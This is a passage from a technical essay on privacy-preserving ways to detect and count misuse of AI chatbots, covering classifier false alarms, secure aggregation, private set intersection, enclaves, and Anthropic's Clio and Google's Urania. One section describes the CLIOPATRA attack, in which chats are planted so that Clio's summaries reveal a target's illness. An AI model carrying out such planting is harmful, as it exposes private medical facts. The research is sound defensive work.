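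A count doesn't accuse anyone, so low precision might seem harmless there, provided someone corrects for the false alarms. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 does this, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. If F is the number of flags, N the number of conversations, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the estimated number of harmful conversations is

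$$\hat H=\frac{F-Na}{d-a}=\frac{1{,}000{,}899-1{,}000{,}000}{0.9-0.001}=1{,}000.$$

The estimate is exactly right because the example uses the exact false-alarm rate. Suppose the real rate is 0.101% but the provider believes it is 0.100%. The classifier produces about 10,000 more false alarms, the formula treats them as evidence of harm, and the estimate rises by 10,000/0.899, or about 11,000. The provider would report roughly 12,000 harmful conversations instead of 1,000. If the real rate is 0.099%, it would report about −10,000 harmful conversations.

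An error of 0.001 percentage points in the false-alarm rate therefore distorts the estimate several thousand times as much as the central design's privacy noise. To reduce the rate's standard error to that level, reviewers would have to read and label about 10 million harmless private conversations, which at a minute each would take more than 80 years of full-time work. Getting the estimate to within 1,000 would take about 1.2 billion labels, more than all the traffic in the example. Even a perfectly known rate would leave an error of about 1,100, because the number of false alarms varies by chance.

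Published tests are far below this scale. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety API in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), found no false alarms in three of its categories of harm. But each category had only 115 to 118 harmless English examples, so the results could not rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

The false-positive rate also changes with the traffic. The same API wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless examples written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of English ones, although the Ukrainian sample was small and its wording may explain the gap. The detector of hijacked agents flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of the harder ones. After an outbreak of bird flu, nurses and farmers would ask many more harmless questions that a biological classifier is likely to flag, and a correction based on last month's rate would misreport them as a surge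 in misuse. Lee and colleagues show that the formula tolerates a change in how common the target is, but it still requires the error rates to stay constant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the formula indiscriminately and notes that it becomes unstable as the classifier gets worse.

Checking the flags directly takes much less work. Reviewers could read a random 10,000 of the million flagged conversations and expect to find about nine harmful ones. That scales up to 900 detected cases, give or take about 300, and dividing by the detection rate gives the total. This still intrudes on the privacy of 10,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. It also depends on careful reviewers, because wrongly judging one harmless conversation in a thousand to be harmful would double the estimate. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge its models' answers in mental-health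 conversations, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

A second classifier could first reduce the number of flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first classifier's, about 1,000 false alarms and 810 true cases would remain. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because both classifiers will often wrongly flag the same prompt, such as one from a crime novelist.

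### What a private count can reveal

Private counts suit harms that are individually small but reach many people. For a scam with thousands of victims, privacy noise is a minor problem in the central design, and whether the count is meaningful depends on the classifier. The count can still be useless if the privacy guarantee protects the wrong unit. The studio behind the AI-played dating profiles, for example, was a business customer. Suppose a provider protects whole organisations, counting at most 1,000 flags from each, and the studio uses one account. The studio then adds at most 1,000 to a figure with noise of about 1,400, so the guarantee hides it just as it would hide an honest bank. For consumer fraud, it therefore makes more sense to protect the people in the conversations than the companies that run them, even if business customers dislike it.

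A coordinated campaign would appear only as a rise in the number of flags, which wouldn't show that the accounts were connected. The 3,500 accounts of the Alibaba-linked campaign would far exceed the central design's noise if a classifier flagged them. But over a billion conversations, an increase of 0.0005 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would also produce 5,000 extra flags. Counting repeated text may work better than counting flags, because that campaign's accounts shared a prompt, and methods like Apple's are designed to find text that many people share. A provider running the central design could search for unusual phrases that recur across hundreds of accounts without exposing any phrase that only one account uses. It would have to discard the standing instructions of popular apps, which also recur, and the campaign's operators could start rewording their prompt.

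The noise protects the lone bird-flu researcher. With noise of scale 1, an official trying to tell a true count of one from a true count of zero would be wrong about 30% of the time, even with a flawless classifier, if both counts were equally likely beforehand. Less noise would make the guess easier but weaken everyone's protection, because differential privacy protects every individual equally, guilty or not. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a particular scientist is among the flagged users. A count at ε = 1 can raise that to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, so long as other people's data carry no information about her. No court would issue a warrant on a probability that low, and a procedure that did single her out would break the privacy guarantee.

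Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, tried to avoid this problem by guaranteeing privacy to a protected group but not to a targeted one, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. An investigator starts from a known target and checks that person's contacts. When this turns up no new targets, the algorithm ranks the remaining people by how closely they connect to the targets found so far, adds Laplace noise to the rankings, and picks whom to check next. In simulations on two large social networks, it found almost as many targets as a search without the noise.

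The method limits what outsiders can learn about innocent people's contacts from the list of targets it produces. It doesn't hide who belongs to which group, and the investigator still has direct access to the network and carries out background checks on people who turn out to be innocent. An AI provider could use the method to choose which accounts to investigate before a referral, but this would require links between accounts and an identity to check, which the provider often lacks.

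## Theory of combining records held by different companies

A provider can count its own flagged users accurately and add a little noise before publishing the figure. When a harm is spread over several providers, somebody has to add up their counts, but each provider may not want anyone to see its own count. A high count can make a company look negligent when it just has a better classifier. Cryptographers have developed ways to compute a joint result while each company keeps its own records.

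### Adding up secret counts

In secure aggregation, each provider splits its count into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. Suppose three providers have flagged 40, 7 and 12 accounts for a new scam. They calculate modulo 1,000, so they keep only the last three digits of any sum. Provider A, which flagged 40 accounts, picks 613 at random for the first server. It then sends 427 to the second, because 613 + 427 = 1,040, which leaves 40.

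| | Count | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 40 | 613 | 427 |
| Provider B | 7 | 250 | 757 |
| Provider C | 12 | 901 | 111 |
| Total, modulo 1,000 | 59 | 764 | 295 |

The share 613 reveals nothing about A's count to the first server, because any count from 0 to 999 is possible with a suitable second share. Each server adds up its own column and releases only the total. The two totals add up to 1,059, which is 59 modulo 1,000. The modulus must be larger than any possible true total, since a true total of 1,059 would also come out as 59, so real systems use far larger moduli.

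The providers must trust the two servers not to compare shares, because anyone with both 613 and 427 can calculate A's count. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a specification under review at the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), allows for more servers, and individual inputs then stay secret as long as one server is honest.

The total can still reveal one provider's count. If B and C tell each other their counts, they can subtract their combined 19 from the total of 59 and learn that A had 40. According to the IRTF's history of *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), a reviewer raised an extreme version of this problem, in which the servers are also the only contributors. The problem hardly matters when millions of phones contribute, but there are only a few large AI providers. Adding noise could hide a provider's whole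 count, but for counts of up to 100 at ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 141, more than twice the total of 59.

### Rejecting false inputs

Because the servers can't see the counts, they can't detect mistakes or sabotage. Provider C could send shares of 990 instead of 12, and the total would fall to 37. Prio, a system that Dan Boneh and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs invented at Stanford in 2017, prevents this by requiring each contributor to attach a proof that its number is within the permitted range.

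Suppose the largest permitted count is 127. C writes 12 as seven binary digits, 0001100, and splits each digit into shares. Seven binary digits cannot express more than 127, so the servers only need to check that each digit x is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when

$$x(x-1)=0.$$

This works only if the modulus is prime. Modulo 1,000, C could pass off 376 as a digit, because 376 × 375 = 141,000, which also ends in three zeros.

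Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) explains how the servers can check all the digits at once. The contributor constructs a polynomial f that equals the digits at a series of fixed points, and a polynomial g that equals each digit minus 1 at the same points. It multiplies them to get h, and sends the servers shares of all three. The servers set h to zero at the fixed points themselves. They then pick a random point r, each evaluate their shares there, and check together whether

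$$f(r)\,g(r)=h(r).$$

If any digit is invalid, f times g is nonzero at that digit's point, so it differs from h. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points, so checking at a random point r will almost certainly detect the invalid input. The contributor also builds random values into f and g so that their values at r don't reveal the digits.

The proof can't show that a count is true, so C could report 0 instead of 12 and pass. Barnes and colleagues also warn that a dishonest server can change the result undetected by altering its own total. If server 1 released 864 instead of 764, the combined result would be 159. If one server goes offline, there is no result.

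The specification has two versions. Prio3 computes sums, averages and histograms. Poplar1 finds strings that many contributors share, such as a web address in scam messages, without needing a list of addresses in advance. The servers count how many strings begin with each possible prefix, discard the rare prefixes, and extend the common ones a step at a time. If each flagged account contributed one address, the servers could find an address that 200 accounts at several companies were sending out. They would also learn how many of the contributed addresses began with each shorter prefix they checked.

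The IRTF's cryptography group adopted the first draft in April 2022, and the final poll opened on 18 October 2026. The result will be an informational document rather than a formal standard. The companion protocol, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), sets out how the parties exchange messages and was still a draft in July 2026.

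### A health system that sent totals to authorities

Public authorities have already received statistics this way. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a system that warned phone users who had been near an infected person, and health authorities wanted to know how many warnings the phones displayed. If a user agreed to take part, their phone added noise to its answer, split the result into two shares and encrypted each share for a different server. Apple or Google checked that a genuine phone had sent the data, removed the network address and forwarded the shares, which neither company could read.

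In the United States, the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) ran one server and the National Cancer Institute ran the other. MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centres for the US government, combined the two totals for the health authorities. ISRG reported processing over 12 billion metrics. Apple and Google shut down exposure notifications in September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*, so the system is no longer a working model to copy.

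Each phone's noise alone gave weak protection (ε = 8, where a lower ε means stronger protection). Adding up answers from 100,000 phones lowered ε to about 0.84, apart from a 1-in-100,000 chance of a larger leak, because nobody could tell which phone had sent which answer. The error in each count was only about 6. With 10,000 phones and the same chance of a larger leak, ε was barely below 8. Ten AI providers are too few to get protection this way, so their system would have to add the necessary noise to the total.

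The calculations for ten weekly counts would take almost no computing power, but getting independent organisations to run the system together is harder. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022), written by an ISRG engineer, describes placing the two servers on rival clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that no one company could combine the shares. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times to read a file on Google's, and an error in setting up any of these steps could have undermined the privacy guarantee. Testing was difficult because corrupted intermediate results look exactly like valid ones. ISRG now runs a successor called Divvi Up, which handles billions of contributions, including some from the Firefox browser. Even so, *Production Multi-Party Computation via the Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) says that practical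 deployments of this kind of computation remain rare.

### Finding what two lists share

A total count can't show whether two companies are dealing with the same criminal. In the refund scheme, neither provider B nor the customer-service company could have known that the same web address appeared in both their records without seeing some of the other's. Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists without learning anything else about each other's lists.

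Two companies can match their records by exchanging hashes of phone numbers, because the same number always gives the same hash. However, anyone who obtains the hashes can work out the numbers. A British mobile number consists of 07 and nine more digits, which allows at most a billion possibilities. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in 100 seconds and see which ones match. Mixing a secret key into the hashes would stop outsiders from doing this, but both companies would need the key, so they could still do it to each other.

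The Diffie–Hellman version, which takes its name from a 1970s method for agreeing on secret keys, gives each company a secret of its own. Here it is with tiny numbers, calculating modulo 23, so that each result is the remainder after division by 23:

1. Both companies hash their phone numbers with the same public function. A number on both lists hashes to 4.
2. Company A chooses the secret exponent 3 and sends 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. Company B chooses 5 and sends 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12.
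3. Each company raises what it receives to its own exponent. B turns 18 into 18⁵, which leaves 3. A turns 12 into 12³, which also leaves 3.
4. They compare the results. The two 3s match because (4³)⁵ and (4⁵)³ are the same number. A phone number that appears only on B's list and hashes to 9 comes out as 6, and matches nothing.

Anyone could find these exponents by trial and error, but there is no known practical way to do so on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. A can still hash every British phone number, but it can't apply B's exponent to them, so it can test a guess only by adding it to its own list. B sees the length of that list and can refuse one with a billion entries.

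B cannot tell whether A compiled a shorter list honestly. A could add the phone numbers of a few people it was curious about and learn whether B had flagged them. If B shuffles A's entries before returning them, A learns only how many match, which is enough for an authority that wants a count. Each company has to do a fairly heavy calculation for every entry, and ten providers that compare lists two at a time need 45 comparisons. The entries must also match exactly, so the method cannot be used on the refund group's cards and email addresses.

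### Apple's plan for matching photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use a form of set intersection to find child sexual abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. It wanted to detect collections of images already known to child safety organisations, without learning anything about a customer's other photos.

The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo before uploading it. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when someone crops or resizes the picture. The phone also carried an encrypted table of the known images' hashes. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) goes through the mathematics, which extends the method above. Apple holds a secret exponent a and publishes gᵃ, where g is a fixed public number. For a listed image with hash h, the table contains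 hᵃ. The phone looks up the entry P for its photo, picks random numbers r and t, and computes

$$Q=h^{r}g^{t},\qquad S=P^{r}(g^{a})^{t}.$$

The phone uses S as an encryption key and sends Q to Apple with the encrypted data, which Apple called a safety voucher. If the photo is on the list, P = hᵃ, so S = Qᵃ, and Apple can compute the key from Q. If it isn't, S looks random to Apple, which can't decrypt the voucher. The phone can't tell whether the photo is on the list.

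A single match would not let Apple see the photo, because each voucher contained only one share of a second key and Apple needed more than a set number of shares to reconstruct it. If two shares were needed, for example, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share a point on that line. Two points are enough to calculate the height, while one reveals nothing about it. Apple planned to require about 30 matches. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos, disable the account if the images were illegal, and report it to a child safety organisation.

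To stop Apple from counting matches below the threshold, phones would also send synthetic vouchers that looked like matches but contained useless shares. Apple might see 95 apparent matches, of which only 25 were real, and be unable to distinguish the real ones from the synthetic ones. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* criticises the protocol's designers for never quantifying the uncertainty this would create.

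Apple (2021) reported 3 false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photos, and none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher error rate of one in a million, and promised to set a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. The arithmetic is sound if errors are independent. At an error rate of one in a million, someone with five million photos would expect five false matches, and the chance of more than 30 would be far below one in a trillion. But errors might not be independent. Someone who takes forty nearly identical pictures could get forty false matches at once, and an attacker could send a victim pictures designed to match.

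Critics were more worried that a government could press Apple to add a protest poster or a banned cartoon to the list, and that phones would search for it in the same way. New America, a US think tank, described "significant and very concerning implications for user privacy" in *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). The encryption made this worry harder to dismiss because customers could not read the list on their own phones.

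Apple accepted that a child safety organisation might supply hashes of images that did not show child abuse, either by mistake or under coercion. It would therefore include only hashes that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted independently. Every iPhone worldwide would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of it that customers could compare with their own. Auditors could check how Apple had compiled the list, and if a poster matched an entry, human reviewers would reject the match. Decentralized Thoughts adds that the table holding the list had spare room in which Apple could have hidden extra entries, and describes a proof that could rule this out.

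These measures would have made it hard to change the list secretly, but they could not have stopped two governments from agreeing to widen it, or one government from pressuring the reviewers. Apple postponed the plan within about a month and had abandoned it by August 2023, according to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. The stated error rates are therefore only test results and targets.

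A similar system could look for known scam addresses or jailbreak prompts in AI traffic, but it would miss anything new. If an authority kept its list secret, the providers, like Apple's customers, would not know what they were helping to search for.

### Running approved code in an enclave

Set intersection can only compare entries, but an enclave, a protected area of a processor, can run almost any program on several companies' data, including a language model that reads conversations. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the company operating the machine can't read it. Before sending any data, an outsider can ask for remote attestation, a statement that contains a hash of the running code and is signed with a key built into the chip. The outsider compares this hash with the hash of code that anyone can inspect, and the two differ if the operator has changed one line.

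In the Google system described by Cheu and colleagues, a phone encrypts its data and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data and the amount of noise they must add. A key service running in an enclave gives the decryption key only to programs that match the policy. Phones upload data only if a public log contains both the policy and the key service's code. The processing programs also run in an enclave, where a language model sorts each upload into a category, such as the topic of a voice recording, and another program counts the uploads in each category and adds the noise. The operator can't reset the privacy budget by restarting the system, because restarting it would also destroy the decryption keys.

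Google left the language model's question out of the policy because the noise protects each upload whatever the question is. That is reasonable for a company studying how people use a recording app. If an authority received the results, however, the operator could change the question from "Is this a scam?" to "Is this person planning a protest?" without publishing a new policy.

Users of an enclave must trust the chip maker, and Google's design assumes the maker does not collude with the operator. Flaws in the chip or physical tampering could expose the data. Attestation identifies the code but can't show it is bug-free, and every security update changes the hash, so someone must inspect the new version. Information can also leak through side channels such as timing. If flagged conversations take a second longer to process, an operator who measures processing times can guess which ones they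 are. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent such leaks.

Enclaves also limit which models can do the reading. Google's system used a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its engineers planned to add graphics processors to run models with more than 20 billion.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Appeals are a problem because a user may complain about a wrong flag when nobody can read the conversation to check. Some critics would object even to an enclave that never failed. The strict definition of end-to-end encryption in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) bars outsiders from learning even whether a message contains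 a particular word. A safety signal about an encrypted message would break that rule even if no human saw the text.

### One possible combined design

Combining these techniques can offset the weaknesses of each. Suppose three providers and a consumer regulator want to detect new refund scams, and the regulator should hear only about weeks with more than 500 flagged accounts.

1. Each provider runs a classifier on its own traffic and counts the flagged accounts. In one week the counts are 220, 90 and 310.
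2. Each provider splits its count into shares for two independent servers and attaches a proof that the count is within the permitted range.
3. The servers check the proofs, add up their shares, and each add noise to their own total.
4. An enclave combines the two noisy totals and compares the result with 500. It sends the regulator a message such as "refund scams, about 617". If the next week's result is 410, it sends nothing.

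No provider's count reaches 500, so none could have raised this alarm alone. The conversations stay with the providers. An attacker who broke into the enclave would find only noisy totals, and one who took over a single server would find random shares. The regulator would still have to investigate by ordinary legal means, because the message doesn't identify an account or provider. As in any private count, a single bird-flu researcher would stay hidden.

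The sum is meaningful only if the providers count the same thing. One might flag any request for a delivery notice that contains a link, while another flags an account only after it has sent a hundred such requests. Secrecy makes these differences hard to discover. If a software update tripled the third provider's flags from 310 to 930, the total would double to 1,240, and the regulator couldn't tell whether scams had surged or which provider to ask. The providers would need a written definition and a shared set of test conversations, and each would have to correct for its own classifier's errors before submitting a count.

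A provider could also submit zero every week. The servers would count it as a participant, and its proof would be valid. An auditor could later compare the submitted counts with the provider's records, but under zero data retention the flagged text would no longer exist. If a provider submitted nothing, the servers would detect the omission, and the regulator would need to know about it, because otherwise it might mistake a drop in the total for a drop in harm.

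A scammer with accounts at all three providers is counted three times, which inflates the total and weakens the privacy guarantee. Because one person can change the total by three, the noise must triple to preserve the guarantee. At ε = 1, if both servers add the full amount, the error in a single week's count rises from 2 to about 6. That error is tolerable, but the calculation assumes one account per person at each provider. Private set intersection could find some of the duplicates through shared phone numbers or cards, but it would also reveal to the companies which people use several AI services, and careful criminals would avoid a match.

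The hardest problem is deciding who may change what the authority asks providers to count. The same servers that add up counts of scams could add up counts of people asking about abortion. Because the providers do the classifying themselves, they would know what the authority was asking and could object, which Apple's customers could not have done. But a government could still compel a provider under its jurisdiction. The enclave's policy could include the full definition of each harm, so that any change would appear in a public log. The parties could also adopt Apple's rule that bodies under two different governments must approve every addition. They would have to protect the threshold in the same way, since a regulator that could lower it from 500 to 1 would receive nearly every count.

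## Controlled tests of private analysis of AI conversations

Counting flagged accounts measures only harms that someone has already defined. Discovering a new kind of scam requires reading conversations without a category in mind. Several AI companies now use language models for this reading and show their staff only descriptions of large groups of conversations. Researchers have tested how well the descriptions match the traffic and whether they expose anyone.

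### Anthropic's Clio

The best-documented system is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues presented in *Clio* (2024) and which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. It works in four steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and summarises what the user asked for, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the summaries into groups and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
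3. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Another model rates each description for privacy from 1 (points to an individual) to 5 (points to nobody), and Clio deletes those that score 1 or 2.

In 2024 this cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think this was partly because Claude was evasive about such material. But Clio received the list of topics before the final sorting, so the test didn't measure whether it could discover a topic by itself. The harmful topics also weren't rare, averaging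 more than 1,000 chats each.

The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. A checking model judged that private information appeared in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The checker had scored 98% on 1,237 examples, some of which Anthropic had made by inserting invented private details into harmless descriptions. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues explain that differential privacy is difficult to apply to free text, so the evidence for Clio's protection comes from tests, which cannot find leaks that nobody thought to look for.

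Clio has also helped Anthropic find coordinated abuse. In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure for sexual role-play. For these searches, however, Anthropic had switched off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff could trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. Both groups were large, so Clio might also have found them with those protections on, but Tamkin and colleagues did not test that.

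Private analysis can also check misuse classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for groups where its scores disagreed with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of role-play on sensitive themes, but often flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. When false alarms can outnumber real cases a thousand to one, finding a category of false alarm may improve an authority's figures more than finding a new harm.

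### An attack and an audit

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could make Clio reveal what a particular person had discussed. They ran their own copy of Clio on real chats from WildChat, a public collection, and added artificial medical chats as targets. Their attacker knew a few facts about the target, such as age, sex and one symptom, and planted chats designed to be grouped with the target's chat and to get the target's illness included in the group's description.

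With Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. An attacker who answered only when a description revealed the disease was always right, but could answer for only 17% of targets. Larger samples gave better protection. An attacker who knew five symptoms could answer for 26% of targets in a sample of 1,000 chats and 2% in a sample of 100,000. Clio normally runs on at least 100,000 chats, though exposing 2% of patients would still be a serious breach.

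In a separate test by Annamalai and colleagues, Clio's automated privacy check did not stop the attack. Across four families of models, the attack extracted the disease from 163 group descriptions, and the checking model rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score because it treated age, sex and symptoms as too common to identify anyone, although in combination they can. Kairouz works at Google and co-designed a rival system, so the study has some conflict of interest. But Anthropic, which received the findings, acknowledged the risk from this kind of attack.

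An audit that Anthropic arranged was more reassuring. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) reported in August, research teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each used Clio to ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic then gave the results to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify a user. They identified nobody, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source program because the group's description repeated some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size in response.

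The audit doesn't show whether the planting attack would work on the real system. The Imperial team worked from finished descriptions, which Anthropic's staff had already reviewed and in a few cases redacted. Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical, since an attacker would not know a study's dates or questions in advance and the chats would have to be picked in a random sample of an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could know the dates and questions.

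Anthropic's argument would be weaker if the results went to a public authority. An authority would probably want the same report every week, so an attacker would know the dates and the questions. The number of chats needed might not stop a well-funded attacker either, since the Alibaba-linked campaign ran to more than 151 million exchanges. An attacker could also plant chats to make a harm look more common than it is. Differential privacy would not prevent that, because it hides the effect of one conversation but not of ten thousand.

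Even without an attacker, Clio's groups are poor evidence of how common a harm is, and Anthropic warned its partners not to use them that way. The instructions for writing descriptions favour clear statements of harm, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked for one, so it can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Running Clio twice on the same data produces different groups. A badly worded question can also produce misleading categories, and the error is hard to notice when nobody is allowed to read the chats. Anthropic's partners first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there failed on Claude traffic, and Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason.

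Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories for measuring how common something is. OpenAI's research system takes roughly this approach. According to Annamalai and colleagues, it removes personal details, sorts chats with five classifiers and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Fixed labels give an attacker less text to extract, but they cannot reveal a type of harm that nobody has created a label for.

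### Google's differentially private framework

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried to produce Clio-like descriptions with differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the published result. Like Clio, their framework, Urania, first converts conversation summaries into embeddings. A private clustering algorithm then calculates the centre of each group, adding enough noise that no single conversation can move it much. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each group, and skips groups that appear too small.

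For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the group's description from those keywords without receiving the conversations, so an instruction planted in a chat cannot make it repeat someone's medical history.

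Every step that accesses the data uses some of the privacy budget, ε. Liu and colleagues tested Urania with several budgets on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio were also recovered by Urania. The ε totals below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics recovered |
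|---|---|
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |
| No privacy noise | 91% |

These privacy guarantees are weak. Even at ε = 5, including one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely, and at that setting Urania lost nearly all the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the largest ε to 300 at the smallest. Between ε = 17 and ε = 14, the number of groups fell by only 11% while the share of topics recovered fell by 36%, which suggests that the noise removes whole kinds of conversation. Liu and colleagues could not tell which kinds, but anyone searching for harm would need to know because unusual conversations are the most likely to disappear.

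The remaining descriptions are also vaguer. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private copy filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Language models acting as judges still preferred Urania's descriptions 62–70% of the time, but both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more sensitive to the lost detail.

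Larger datasets make the noise less damaging. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million real conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The whole analysis had an ε of at most 0.04, so adding any one conversation could make a published result only about 4% more likely. Random sampling helps keep ε low because any given conversation may be left out. The researchers identified about 800 groups, including Met Gala outfits, restaurant menus and floor plans, without looking at any prompts or images.

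The noise still prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their prompts. To select the groups on viral trends, Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept only those that matched trends they had already found in the press, in blogs and on social media. They also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The study is good evidence that private analysis can recover popular uses at scale, but it did not test whether the method could find a scam that nobody had reported.

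### The membership test

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular conversation was in the data. They created 99 artificial conversations on everyday subjects and one sensitive medical conversation. They ran the analysis 200 times, including the medical conversation in half the runs. After each run, the attacker compared each published description with the medical conversation and took a close resemblance as a sign that it had been included.

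The attack was measured by AUC (area under the curve), as were the detectors of hijacked agents. Here, AUC is the chance that a random run with the medical conversation gets a higher resemblance score than a random run without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The attacker's AUC was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private copy of Clio.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) calls this "significantly stronger protection", but the data do not support that claim. With 100 runs of each kind, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04. The gap of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.06, so it could easily be chance.

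The attack was also weak. It barely beat guessing against a system with no formal protection, of the same type from which Annamalai and colleagues later extracted diseases. The test used ε = 21, which allows one conversation to make a result 1.3 billion times as likely. At that setting the mathematical guarantee provides practically no protection, and the low AUC may be due more to the weakness of the attack than to the noise.

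Annamalai and colleagues provide better evidence that the noise works, because they also ran their stronger attack on Urania. Against Clio, every answer the attacker chose to give was correct. Against Urania at ε = 25, only 15% to 51% were correct, depending on the model, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into the description. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. So even a privacy budget too large to guarantee much can make a real attack less accurate, but not reliably.

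### Google's provably private insights

Urania protects what Google publishes, but Google still holds the conversations in readable form. Cheu and colleagues built a system, which Google calls provably private insights, that is meant to hide the input from Google too by processing it in an enclave. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its first named use, in Recorder, the voice-recording app on Google's Pixel phones.

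Phones encrypt and upload some transcripts, but only if their owners have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Inside the enclave, the language model sorts the transcripts into categories such as reminders and business meetings, and the software resets it after every upload so that nothing carries over to the next. Only noisy totals leave the enclave. Google published a chart of topics that it produced with this method at ε = 1.

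Lagzdin and Ramage call this a "user-level" guarantee, but according to Cheu and colleagues the system protects a single upload. Someone who uploads ten transcripts could have a total ε of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 instead of 2.7. Both descriptions could be right if each phone uploads only once per analysis. Developers who want to protect a user for a week currently have to schedule uploads accordingly. Google plans to have the enclave group each user's uploads before counting them.

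Cheu and colleagues also show how an apparently harmless setting can leak information. The amount of noise depends on how many categories one upload may count towards, and the system chooses that limit from a portion of the uploads. If it calculated this limit exactly, an attacker could surround Alice's upload with 99 invented ones, chosen so that the limit would be 2 if she had a recording in an embarrassing category and 1 if she didn't. The system therefore adds noise to this calculation too.

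*Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2026), presented in June, still used Recorder as its example application. It includes a topic chart but doesn't report how often the model picked the right category, so the deployment shows that the system runs on real data but not how accurate it is. Asking for consent is reasonable when a company wants to improve a recording app, but a fraudster would leave the setting off.

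### Rare, disguised and spread-out harm

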